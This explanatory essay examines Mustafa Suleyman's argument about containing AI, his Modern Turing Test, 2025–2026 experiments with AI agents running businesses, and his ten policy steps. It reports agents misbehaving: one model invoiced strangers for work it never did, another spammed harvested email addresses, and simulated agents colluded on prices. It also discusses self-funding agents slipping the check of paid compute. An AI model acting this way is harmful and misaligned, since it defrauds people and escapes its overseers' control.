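# Containment in Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave and its path to humanist superintelligence

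## The book's case that containment is necessary and seems impossible

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by the British technology entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, is about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, the engineering of new or redesigned organisms. Crown published it in the United States on 5 September 2023, according to Kirkus Reviews, and The Bodley Head published the British edition the same year. Suleyman had founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010, and was running Inflection AI when the book appeared. He has led Microsoft AI since March 2024. The book is written in Suleyman's first person. He argues that societies must be able to control AI and synthetic biology, but that history gives little reason to expect they will. The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth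 is titled "Containment Must Be Possible".

### What Suleyman means by containment

Suleyman defines containment as the power to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether still in the laboratory or already in wide use. The definition comes from the third chapter, part of which Rowe (2025) reprinted as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*. In most cases, Suleyman and Bhaskar add, containment means "meaningful control", the ability to stop a particular use, redirect a line of research, or keep a tool away from people who would do harm with it. It combines technical, cultural, legal and political means. Regulation is only one of them, and Suleyman thinks people tend to expect too much of it.

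AI safety researchers often use "containment", or "boxing", to mean running a single AI system in a sealed environment, for instance one with no network connection, so that it cannot act on anything outside. Suleyman uses the word for a property of whole societies. In *Containment for AI*, an essay that restates the book's case, Suleyman (2024) explains that a few things, such as rogue AI malware or an engineered pathogen, do need a sealed box, but AI in general does not. His idea also differs from the Cold War policy of the American diplomat George Kennan, which aimed to hold the Soviet Union behind its borders. He borrows the breadth and patience of Kennan's programme, but said in an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that he does not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary.

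Suleyman uses "the containment problem" to mean the tendency of useful technologies to spread and then have effects that their makers neither intended nor foresaw. Thomas Edison built the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and he was horrified that most people just wanted music. Refrigerator makers thinned the ozone layer without intending to. But governments can limit the effects of a technology that has already spread. Cars are everywhere, yet governments control a good deal of what drivers do with them through licences, speed limits and exhaust rules. Suleyman's definition of containment covers this milder kind of control as well as the power to stop a technology outright. His verdict that containment is "not possible" is far more plausible for stopping a technology than for regulating its use.

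### From waves to the dilemma

Suleyman starts from what he calls a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads widely. He calls each such spread a wave. At the centre of each wave is a general-purpose technology, such as fire, writing or electricity, that makes many further inventions possible. Carl Benz patented his motor car in 1886 and had sold 69 by 1893; some two billion combustion engines now power everything from lawnmowers to container ships. Printing went from Gutenberg's single press to about 1,000 presses in fifty years. Demand and falling costs drive this process and reinforce each other. The waves are also arriving faster. By Suleyman and Bhaskar's count, seven general-purpose technologies emerged in the ten thousand years up to 1000 BCE, and another seven in the last hundred years.

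AI and synthetic biology are the core of the next wave, which also includes robotics, quantum computing and new sources of energy. Suleyman thinks four features make this wave harder to contain than earlier ones.

The first is asymmetry, meaning that a small actor can have a disproportionately large effect. His example, as SuperSummary recounts it, is the Ukrainian engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who helped turn back a Russian force in 2022 with small explosives on cheap drones. A darker example comes from a seminar on technology risks, where a professor said that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. DNA synthesizers now fit on a bench and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. *How the AI revolution will reshape the world* (Suleyman, 2023) describes this asymmetry as a change in who holds power, since the strongest technologies of earlier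 periods belonged mostly to governments and a rich few.

Hyper-evolution, the next feature, is the speed at which designers can test, revise and branch out. It began in software and is reaching biology, where the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022. Omni-use stretches the older term "dual-use", for technology with both civilian and military applications, to cover tools with so many applications that a regulator has no single use to police. Autonomy means that systems act with less and less human direction, and that their makers cannot always predict what they will do. (Suleyman has a name for AI that can reach complex goals with minimal oversight, "artificial capable intelligence".)

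Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that asymmetry and omni-use are features of all technology to some extent, but they do not concede this about autonomy. Their claim that this wave differs in kind from earlier ones therefore rests mainly on autonomy, which in 2023 they had to describe largely as a future development.

The features would make containment hard for anyone who tried it, and Suleyman gives five incentives that will keep most people from trying. The first is national rivalry. After the victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, commentators spoke of China's Sputnik moment, and the Chinese government has an explicit strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's spending on research and development rose from 12 percent of America's to 90 percent by 2020. The second is research culture, because scientists want to publish. DeepMind learned early that leading researchers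 cared about this when they chose where to work. The third is profit. Suleyman gives the example of the Liverpool and Manchester railway, whose backers forecast 250 passengers a day and had 1,200 a day within a month. The fourth is the need for new technology, without which he thinks the world cannot deal with climate change or feed itself, and the fifth is ego.

The case that containment is impossible depends most on competition between states. Suleyman allows that a determined government could in theory restrain researchers, companies and ambitious individuals. But it cannot make its rivals stop. That is a severe problem of agreement and verification, but it is not a law about technology.

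Agreements work only if governments can keep them, and Suleyman expects the wave to weaken governments. He describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens grant the state a monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. Cheap cyberattacks, fabricated media, laboratory accidents and disappearing jobs would make it harder for the state to keep its side of the bargain. Some democracies might decay into what he calls zombie governments, while other states might use the new tools to control their people more completely than any past dictatorship did. He thinks neither kind of state can or will contain the wave.

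Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in their Joint Force Quarterly review of *The Coming Wave*, accept Suleyman's account of the problem but object to his reliance on the nation-state, which he wants to reinforce. They argue that if almost anyone will soon be able to use Chinese or American advances, no state can contain them alone, and the cooperation that containment requires means giving up some sovereignty. The objection is persuasive because Suleyman himself puts rivalry between nations at the top of his list of incentives. But he also knows how hard cooperation is. Before the Copenhagen climate talks of 2009, he helped convene hundreds of NGOs and experts to agree on a common position, and they could not reach consensus on anything.

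This leads to what Suleyman calls the dilemma. If societies leave the technologies open, someone eventually causes a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. If governments impose controls strict enough to prevent that, they end up watching everyone all the time, which is itself a dystopia. Banning development would deprive the world of tools that he thinks it badly needs, and he adds that technologically stagnant societies have tended to collapse. He sees a "narrow path" between these outcomes, which becomes harder to stay on as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful.

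Suleyman puts no numbers on the dilemma. He grants that each extreme disaster may be unlikely but reasonably argues that the potential loss is large enough to demand attention. He also makes a stronger claim, that the bad outcomes come "sooner or later", which follows only if the risks persist and accumulate. A hypothetical disaster with a constant one percent chance each year has about a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a century. But if defences improve and the yearly risk falls quickly enough, the chance of it ever happening can stay well below certainty.

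### Two failures and a partial exception

As evidence that restraint fails, Suleyman cites attempts by rulers or workers to hold back technologies, including the crossbow, the flying shuttle, and the machines the Luddites broke. The two attempts most useful for judging his case were national in scale and lasted for centuries.

One of the book's examples of failed containment is the Ottoman ban on the printing press, which Qureshi (2023) picks out. According to *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010), the Ottomans waited almost three centuries to allow printing in Ottoman Turkish in Arabic characters, though they quickly adopted new military technology. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the first book printed with movable Arabic type in an Arabic-speaking country to 1706, when a Christian deacon produced a psalter in Aleppo. Ibrahim Müteferrika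 started his press in the Ottoman capital two decades later. Printing did eventually arrive, but a delay of nearly three centuries is an odd example of failure, since a government that held back a dangerous form of AI for about thirty years would consider that a great success.

The other is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who resisted outside technology from the seventeenth century. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, a paraphrase of the book, includes it among the attempts that failed in the long run. The resistance lasted more than two centuries, ending after American warships arrived in 1853 and the shogunate found it could not turn them away. Together with the Ottoman appetite for weapons, the case suggests a narrower lesson than Suleyman's. A country can refuse a technology at home for generations, so long as no rival gains a military advantage from it. AI has obvious military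 value, so this lesson supports his pessimism about AI better than it supports his general law.

Suleyman and Bhaskar treat nuclear weapons as an exception, which did not spread like other technologies because the nuclear powers pursued a deliberate policy of nonproliferation and because the weapons are extremely complex and expensive to make. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), states began in 1945 to try to regulate the spread of technologies in peacetime as well as their use in war. The first attempt, the Baruch Plan for international control through the United Nations, failed, but later treaties did better. The expense of making the weapons helped those treaties, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, conspicuous plants that inspectors can look for.

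Suleyman is inconsistent about whether nuclear weapons have been contained. At one point the book describes nuclear technology as having remained contained. In the 2024 essay, he writes that nuclear weapons have "never been truly contained" and are at best "a very partial and uneasy exception", with thousands of warheads still deployed and a long list of accidents and close calls. He goes further in an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*, saying that history as a whole shows technology has never been contained. Yet by his own account, nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s highs. If containment means the ability to control and limit a technology, this record shows a good deal of it, and falls short only if containment requires that nothing go wrong.

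### A forecast and a need

Suleyman acknowledges the apparent contradiction between saying containment is "not possible" and saying it "must be possible." In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), the interviewer suggested that he was arguing for containment while also making the case that, to some extent, it is impossible. He replied that this was exactly right.

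Suleyman's claim that containment is "not possible" is a forecast based on past technologies and present incentives, and he hedges it with "on the face of it". His claim that containment "must be possible" expresses a need. If he is right about the stakes, everyone has a strong reason to want containment, but that is not evidence that anyone can achieve it.

The most charitable reading makes the forecast conditional. Containment will not happen while the incentives stay as they are, so anyone who needs it should try to change them. This makes the two statements consistent, but the book then relies entirely on its ten closing steps to show that the change is feasible. Suleyman could also argue that even a slim chance of containment justifies a large effort when the alternative is catastrophe. That argument is sound but incomplete, because the attempt carries its own risks. By his own account,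 trying too hard could lead to a surveillance state.

In "AI's Wave," their 2024 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book is devoted to arguing that containment is "not possible," and they find many of the proposals that follow naive. They also ask whether Suleyman has fallen into pessimism aversion, his term for the habit of looking away from frightening conclusions. He warns against this bias in the first chapter and uses it to answer people who expect slower change or sturdier institutions than he does. That answer is weak because a motive for believing something has no bearing on whether the belief is true, and as Mitcham and Fuchs demonstrate, a critic can turn the same diagnosis on Suleyman.

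### Whether the history is selective

Suleyman bases his forecast on history, but the way he chooses his cases is a problem. His law is about foundational technologies, and a technology becomes foundational by spreading, so any that a society stopped early are left out. Counting the two dozen general-purpose technologies in his account therefore can't show how often restraint works. An ethicist from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, writing for interest.co.nz, objects more broadly that arguments of this type repeat an old determinism, the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them. Suleyman denies being a determinist and attributes the spread to human motives, though he also writes that expansion is in technology's inherent nature.

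A fairer test would look for restraint. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set up the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to collect cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern about harms that would not directly affect that actor. This demanding definition excludes technologies that nobody much wanted and those that people gave up out of fear for themselves, which probably rules out much of nuclear restraint. Human cloning is a plausible candidate. No one has credibly reported a cloned baby since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many countries forbid the attempt. But such norms can be fragile. In 2018 a rogue professor's work on human embryos in China led to the birth of twins with edited genomes and shocked other scientists.

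Suleyman and Bhaskar mention some of the counterexamples, including the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, through which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They call these "glimmers of containment" but rule them out because none arrested a whole wave of general-purpose technology. That standard is stricter than the book's definition of containment, which requires only meaningful control and can be met by stopping one use. The Montreal Protocol easily meets the definition, but almost nothing could meet the stricter standard. Suleyman does not even want AI to meet it, since he writes in the 2024 essay that the aim is to keep the technology safe and controlled, not to stop it.

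Suleyman could better reply that AI is harder to contain than ozone-depleting chemicals or human cloning. The ozone treaty dealt with a small family of chemicals for which industry could find substitutes, and a cloned baby brings hardly anyone money or military strength. AI is cheap to copy, useful in nearly every trade and of interest to every army. He writes that a general technology of this sort will always be harder to contain than a "constrained, single-task technology". The comparison with nuclear weapons, which never became cheap to replicate, also supports him. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that AI may take considerable investment at first, but that much of it will then be relatively easy to replicate or adapt.

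The reply is strong for AI as a whole and weaker for the most advanced systems. Suleyman reports that the computation behind the best models grew by nine orders of magnitude in less than ten years, and that Inflection could match GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, with a system one twenty-fifth the size. The most advanced systems are therefore getting more expensive to build, while older capabilities are getting cheaper to reproduce. Conditions for the most advanced systems look a little like the nuclear case, with few builders and enormous costs, but within a few years they look more like those of the printing press. Restraint might then delay a dangerous capability without stopping it from eventually spreading, and the value of the delay would depend on how people used the time.

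## Artificial capable intelligence and the Modern Turing Test

People would have to know how close the dangerous capability was to use such a delay well. Autonomy was still largely a forecast when the book appeared, so Suleyman needed a way to tell when it had arrived. He proposed the category of artificial capable intelligence (ACI), which is AI that can reach complex real-world goals with minimal oversight. His test for it, the Modern Turing Test, requires an AI to make $1 million.

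### Why the old test stopped being informative

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which human judges hold a typed conversation with an unseen partner and guess whether it is a person or a machine. If they can't tell, the machine counts as intelligent. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) wrote that large language models had arguably passed already, but that this didn't clarify what the systems could achieve or how they would affect society. The month before, he had told Bloomberg that the test does not show whether a system can plan over long periods, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*.

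The history of the test supports him. Fortune credits the first pass, in 2014, to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy. That result is disputed, but even people who accepted it had no reason to think the program could do anything except chat. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that two large language models have since convinced people that they were human. Those models are far more useful than Goostman was, so a test that gives the same result for both is a poor guide to capability.

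Suleyman also thought the public debate covered only the AI already in people's phones and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks and which he considered speculative. He placed artificial capable intelligence (ACI) between the two. A company could connect such a system to its records and have it sell, hire, lobby and plan, with a small team of managers checking the work. The same abilities would help someone win an election or break into a rival's computers. Because none of this requires the machine to be conscious or brilliant at everything, he thought it would be a mistake to wait for AGI before worrying.

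### What the machine has to do

An AI passes the Modern Turing Test if it can carry out the order "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" with $100,000 to invest. It would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts, and create and run the marketing. Suleyman lets people give approval at various points, open the bank account and sign the documents, but the AI has to do the rest of the work.

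The instruction to "make $1 million" is ambiguous. It could mean $1 million in sales, which at a 10 percent margin would bring in only $100,000 of profit. It could also mean turning the initial $100,000 into $1 million, which requires $900,000 of profit and is much harder. The money would have to grow by about 47 percent every month if "a few months" means six, and more than double every month if it means three.

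*Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported on 6 January 2026 that Suleyman had restated the test in a post on X, where he called ACI the next big milestone he was watching for on the way to AGI. He asked, "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" (quoted in full in telecomlive.in's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman*). This wording settles the ambiguity in favour of the harder reading and adds the word "legally", but it leaves out the retail platform and the deadline. The new version still needs the 2023 time limit. Without one the test is trivial, because $100,000 in an index fund that returns 7 percent a year becomes $1 million in about 34 years.

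### The forecast and what happened

In July 2023 Suleyman wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away". A month earlier, Fortune had reported his firmer prediction that AI would pass the test within two years. In the July essay he named hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into subgoals and completing them all) and reliable memory as the main technical obstacles. He also thought there should be a conversation, "and, likely, a pause", before anyone released such a system.

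The two years ended in July 2025 without a pass, and nobody had publicly documented one by early December 2026. In July 2023 he gave only the earliest plausible date, so he wasn't strictly wrong, but he was too optimistic about how quickly the ingredients would combine. There was no pause either. Some people had begun giving AI money even before he wrote, as in HustleGPT, a project from earlier in 2023 that Information Age describes, in which GPT-4 was to build a business from $100. By 2026 several groups were giving agents bank accounts and publishing the results.

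### Agents with shops and bank accounts

The best-documented early attempt was a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, and the AI testing company Andon Labs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop from a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

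The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) went better. It used newer models with better tools in shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The agent still needed a great deal of human help, including on legal matters. It nearly signed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids, and it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

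Both phases gave the agent a building full of customers who already knew about it, which most new businesses lack. Andon Labs' main simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, also provides ready customers. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers by email, haggling with them and handling late deliveries and refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the table with an average final bank balance of $15,514.70 over five runs, about 31 times its starting money. This is weaker evidence of passing the Modern Turing Test than the multiple suggests, because one machine can absorb only so much investment, which makes multiplying $500 far easier than multiplying $100,000. The balance is also well below the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could reach, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

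Models that do well in this simulation can do badly when they have to find their own customers. GPT-5.6 Sol averages $9,619 on Vending-Bench 2. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the same model took over a real iPhone app for 24 hours with $350. It improved the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach users. The app gained five users and no revenue.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. If a few of those strangers had paid, Qwen would have had the best result, so the word "legally" in Suleyman's test matters. Vending Times'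 *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a simulation, where rival agents began coordinating their prices by email once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street.

The closest thing so far to Suleyman's test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models choose their own business ideas and compete for profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. The agents had bank accounts, card payments, web hosting and email. Andon Labs banned cold outreach and human help, and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

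All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, about 18 percent of their capital, before the cost of running the models. Fable made 11 of the sales, mostly energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes, but it spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Astra sold nothing and came first, with an average loss of $89. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Every sale came through Google ads. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 percent for a typical human-run business.

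Andon Labs concludes that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The conversion rate gives that some support. The losses don't show that Fable would have failed over three months, because 77 hours is too short for most advertising to pay for itself and five businesses per model is a tiny sample. They do show how far the models are from the pace that Suleyman's test requires, since a business that only breaks even has made none of the $900,000 profit needed to pass.

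Evidence from longer trials is more limited. Andon Labs also has an AI agent, Luna, running a real shop in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says a reporter who visited in September found no customers and mounting losses. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* says Google's Gemini lost $6,000 at Andon Labs' Stockholm café before a GPT model replaced it.

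### A measure that does not depend on profit

AI agents are still improving despite these losses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

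Someone who works full-time for three months puts in about 500 hours, a little over four doublings from 27 hours. If the trend held, models would reach tasks of that length in about fifteen months, or early 2028. But these would be tasks like METR's, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as self-contained and specified well enough for a new hire with no knowledge of the project to do. Running a business is not such a task, because nobody specifies which product to sell or who might want it.

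METR's own results suggest that this difference matters. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model much more easily on problems whose answers a computer can check than on problems where success is vague or slow to appear. In starting a business, success is both, which probably explains much of the gap between the time horizons and the bank balances.

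### What a pass would prove

Most people would fail the Modern Turing Test, as Hackaday (2023) pointed out when Suleyman proposed it. Suleyman partly answers this by saying that he is not testing whether the machine is intelligent as such. But he places ACI before AGI, and a machine that matched an ordinary professional at everything would probably still fail to multiply its money by ten in a few months. The test may therefore be harder than the milestone it is supposed to detect. In a 2026 interview with the Financial Times, summarised by Stellar Moments, he expected "professional-grade AGI", able to do most of a professional's daily tasks, within 12 to 18 months for white-collar work. Such a system could keep the books for every shop in a city and put many accountants out of work without passing the test.

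A pass could also be luck. If a venture has a 1 percent chance of succeeding by luck alone, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Those attempts would require $10 million, which limits how many any one group can make, but thousands of unconnected people might each try once, and the public would hear mainly about the ones who succeeded. Hackaday notes that successful founders often fail with their next company, so passing is weak evidence of skill even for a human.

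Repeating the test would fix most of this. Suppose one group announced ten attempts in advance and at least three succeeded. Luck would be a poor explanation, because if each attempt had a 1 percent chance of succeeding by luck, the chance of three or more successes would be about one in 9,000. But the attempts would have to be independent. Ten copies of one model might all pick the same fashionable product and succeed or fail together.

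Competition is a harder problem, and repeating the test does not solve it. Profit depends on being better or cheaper than other sellers. If every shopkeeper had the same excellent agent, competition would remove the easy profits, and an agent that passed one year might fail the next with its abilities unchanged. Repeated failures could therefore mean either that agents are weak or that capable agents are widespread.

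The best argument for the test is that it measures effects in the world, as a warning signal must. Simulations evidently don't do this well enough. Anyone who had looked only at Vending-Bench 2 would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to make money. Profit also matters for containment in itself. Anthropic observes that an AI that could improve and support itself without help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life". At present an agent stops when someone stops paying for its computing. One that could reliably cover its own costs would be free of that check, and criminals could use it to fund other activities.

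That argument supports a much lower bar than a tenfold return. An agent that reliably broke even after paying for its own computing would deserve attention, and researchers could track progress towards that with figures such as Fable's conversion rate. Comparing agents with people would also help. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" based on useful work instead of fooling judges. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) uses a skilled professional's performance as the standard, which removes most of the luck.

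Suleyman's version is easier to remember than any of these, which helps in a public warning. But by the time an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on demand, weaker systems would have been able to support themselves for some time. He also did not say what should happen when a system passes. He wanted a pause before release, but did not specify who would call it or what conditions would end it.

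## The ten steps toward containment

Licences for the most capable AI systems, which could give a government the power to call such a pause, are among the proposals in the book's last chapter. Suleyman arranges its ten steps as concentric circles. The innermost involves the few people who build the technology, and each later one brings in more of society. He thinks no single step would be enough. P2P Foundation reproduces the chapter's headings, which in order come to this:

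1. Technical safety: develop concrete ways to reduce harm and keep control of a system.
2. Audits: let outsiders check that those measures work.
3. Choke points: use bottlenecks in the supply chain to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: bring critics into the laboratories, so that developers build in controls from the start.
5. Businesses: give companies a legal purpose besides profit.
6. Governments: have states build technology themselves, license frontier systems and tax automation.
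7. Alliances: harmonise laws and programmes through treaties.
8. Culture: share failures openly, as the aviation industry does.
9. Movements: organise public pressure on everyone above.
10. The narrow path: make the other nine reinforce one another, and keep doing so indefinitely.

Suleyman draws on the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose plan against engineered pandemics is to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, detect trouble early and defend against what gets through. A reviewer on LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page objects that some cult or criminal gang will always do the wrong thing. Esvelt's plan partly answers this, since it includes detection and defence for when that happens.

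Technical safety, audits, choke points and alliances are the easiest steps to check against events, because each asks for something specific.

### An Apollo programme for safety

Suleyman wants governments and companies to take on AI safety and biosafety as the United States took on the Moon landings. The hardest goal is a "bulletproof off switch" for any technology that threatens to run out of control. He wants the law to require frontier companies to spend a minimum portion of their research budgets on safety and to share their findings. Gervet's notes on the book give the suggested portion as "say 20%". In October 2023, a group that included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate asked companies and governments for at least a third, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

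The original Apollo programme took about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, which Lawfare puts at $100 billion today. A 20 percent rule would raise that much only if the companies it covered spent $500 billion a year on research.

Neither Congress nor the European Union has passed such a rule. The closest trial was OpenAI's voluntary promise in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much.

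A legal minimum would make such a promise harder to drop, but someone would have to define what counts as safety spending. In a 2023 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said Inflection used the same alignment methods as everyone else, and that these made models both easier to control and better at their tasks. A company could therefore count much of its ordinary product work toward its 20 percent.

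IFP, a Washington think tank, instead proposes a conditional rule. If automated AI research passed a risk threshold, companies would get incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or new applications. This would tie the effort to the danger, but regulators would have to set the threshold as well as decide what counts.

In their Issues in Science and Technology review, Mitcham and Fuchs call the policy proposals the most provocative and problematic part of the book, and the Apollo idea is their main example. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the Moon and raising people out of poverty. The Moon landing was daunting but well defined. They consider AI safety a "wicked problem", one where people disagree even about what would count as a solution, so money alone cannot solve it.

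Suleyman could answer that parts of the problem are ordinary engineering. Engineers can find out whether an off switch works in a given test, or whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet. But a new model may get past controls that held the last one, so the tests have to be repeated, and Suleyman writes that a powerful enough AI might discard its own safety features. An Apollo-sized budget would pay for useful work, but that work would have no end point comparable to the moon landing.

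### Audits and who would do them

Suleyman wants every system tested by government-funded red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. He also wants companies to screen all synthesised DNA and verify the identity of customers who connect to powerful models. When asked in 2023 which voluntary commitments should become law, he put "scale audits" first, which would make companies disclose the size of their latest model. He put a framework for dangerous abilities, such as coaching someone to make a biological weapon, second.

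Suleyman's own attempt at outside oversight had gone badly. He spent two years helping to set up an ethics board at Google with nine independent members, who could not block a technology and saw only what the company showed them. When Google announced the board, activists campaigned against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, she left, and the board collapsed within about a week. Suleyman also doubted that academics could do the job, because a young researcher who learns a laboratory's secrets may soon work for its competitor. He preferred commercial security testers, who already hold clearances and would lose business if they leaked.

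The European Commission now has far more power than that board had. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American oversight is more improvised. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, while three states had passed laws on safety frameworks. Stopping a release is containment in Suleyman's sense, but without stated criteria, companies can't prepare for the test and the public can't tell whether it measures danger. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* finds related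 faults in the testing scheme under Executive Order 14409, which combines setting standards with checking compliance and has no criteria for choosing its "trusted partners".

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make auditing more regular. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) explains that the Department of Commerce would license independent auditors. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years would have to hire one. Because developers would choose their own auditors, even formally independent auditors would have a reason to be lenient. ARI objects that the private market for auditors will take years to develop and that the bill would override state safeguards.

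Suleyman returned to the subject in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. In an interview for *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman said "Now's the time for coordination" and explained that this meant disclosing models' capabilities to responsible third parties. He named four obstacles to embedding evaluators in laboratories: finding a neutral third party, defining what the evaluators would do, setting a start date and settling details with regulators.

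None of these is a technical barrier, and a company can define the access and pick the date itself if it is deciding only for its own offices. Neutrality is harder because, as he said in 2023, many of the people able to do the work may want a job at one of the laboratories. Disclosure alone would leave evaluators as powerless to stop a release as Google's board was.

### Chips and the time they bought

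Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. Suleyman wants governments to use such choke points to slow development while regulators and defensive technologies catch up. The United States had already begun using them in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

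In 2023 Suleyman did not think the restrictions were holding Chinese companies back much. Nvidia had made a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H800, and buyers could compensate by linking more of them together. He guessed that this slowed the companies by 30 to 50 percent, and he expected the restrictions to matter much more with the next generation of chips, which the companies would not get at all. The US government restricted the H800 in October 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The deal excluded the newer Blackwell chips.

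Suleyman's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. He reports that computation grew by nine orders of magnitude in a decade, or about eightfold a year. If a Chinese company must buy 50 percent more chips to do the same work, it falls behind by log 1.5 / log 8, or about 0.2 years (ten weeks). He also says each generation of chips gives two to three times as much computation per dollar, so a company one generation behind in chips is about four to six months behind. These estimates assume equal budgets and ignore smuggling, chips rented abroad and better algorithms.

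In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the leaders. That is consistent with the estimate, but it doesn't show that the controls caused the gap, since American companies were ahead before the controls began. The controls probably gained some time, but a few months is not long for a legislature to act.

The Chinese models are also the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2023 Suleyman was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. He was wrong by a wide margin. The error matters for containment because the gap is roughly how long defenders have after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before anyone can download an open model that has it. The Coming Wave would ban the open release of powerful models, and Suleyman concedes that enforcing such limits could mean censorship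 beyond national borders, which some people would see as American hegemony. An American law could stop American companies from publishing their models but would not bind Chinese developers.

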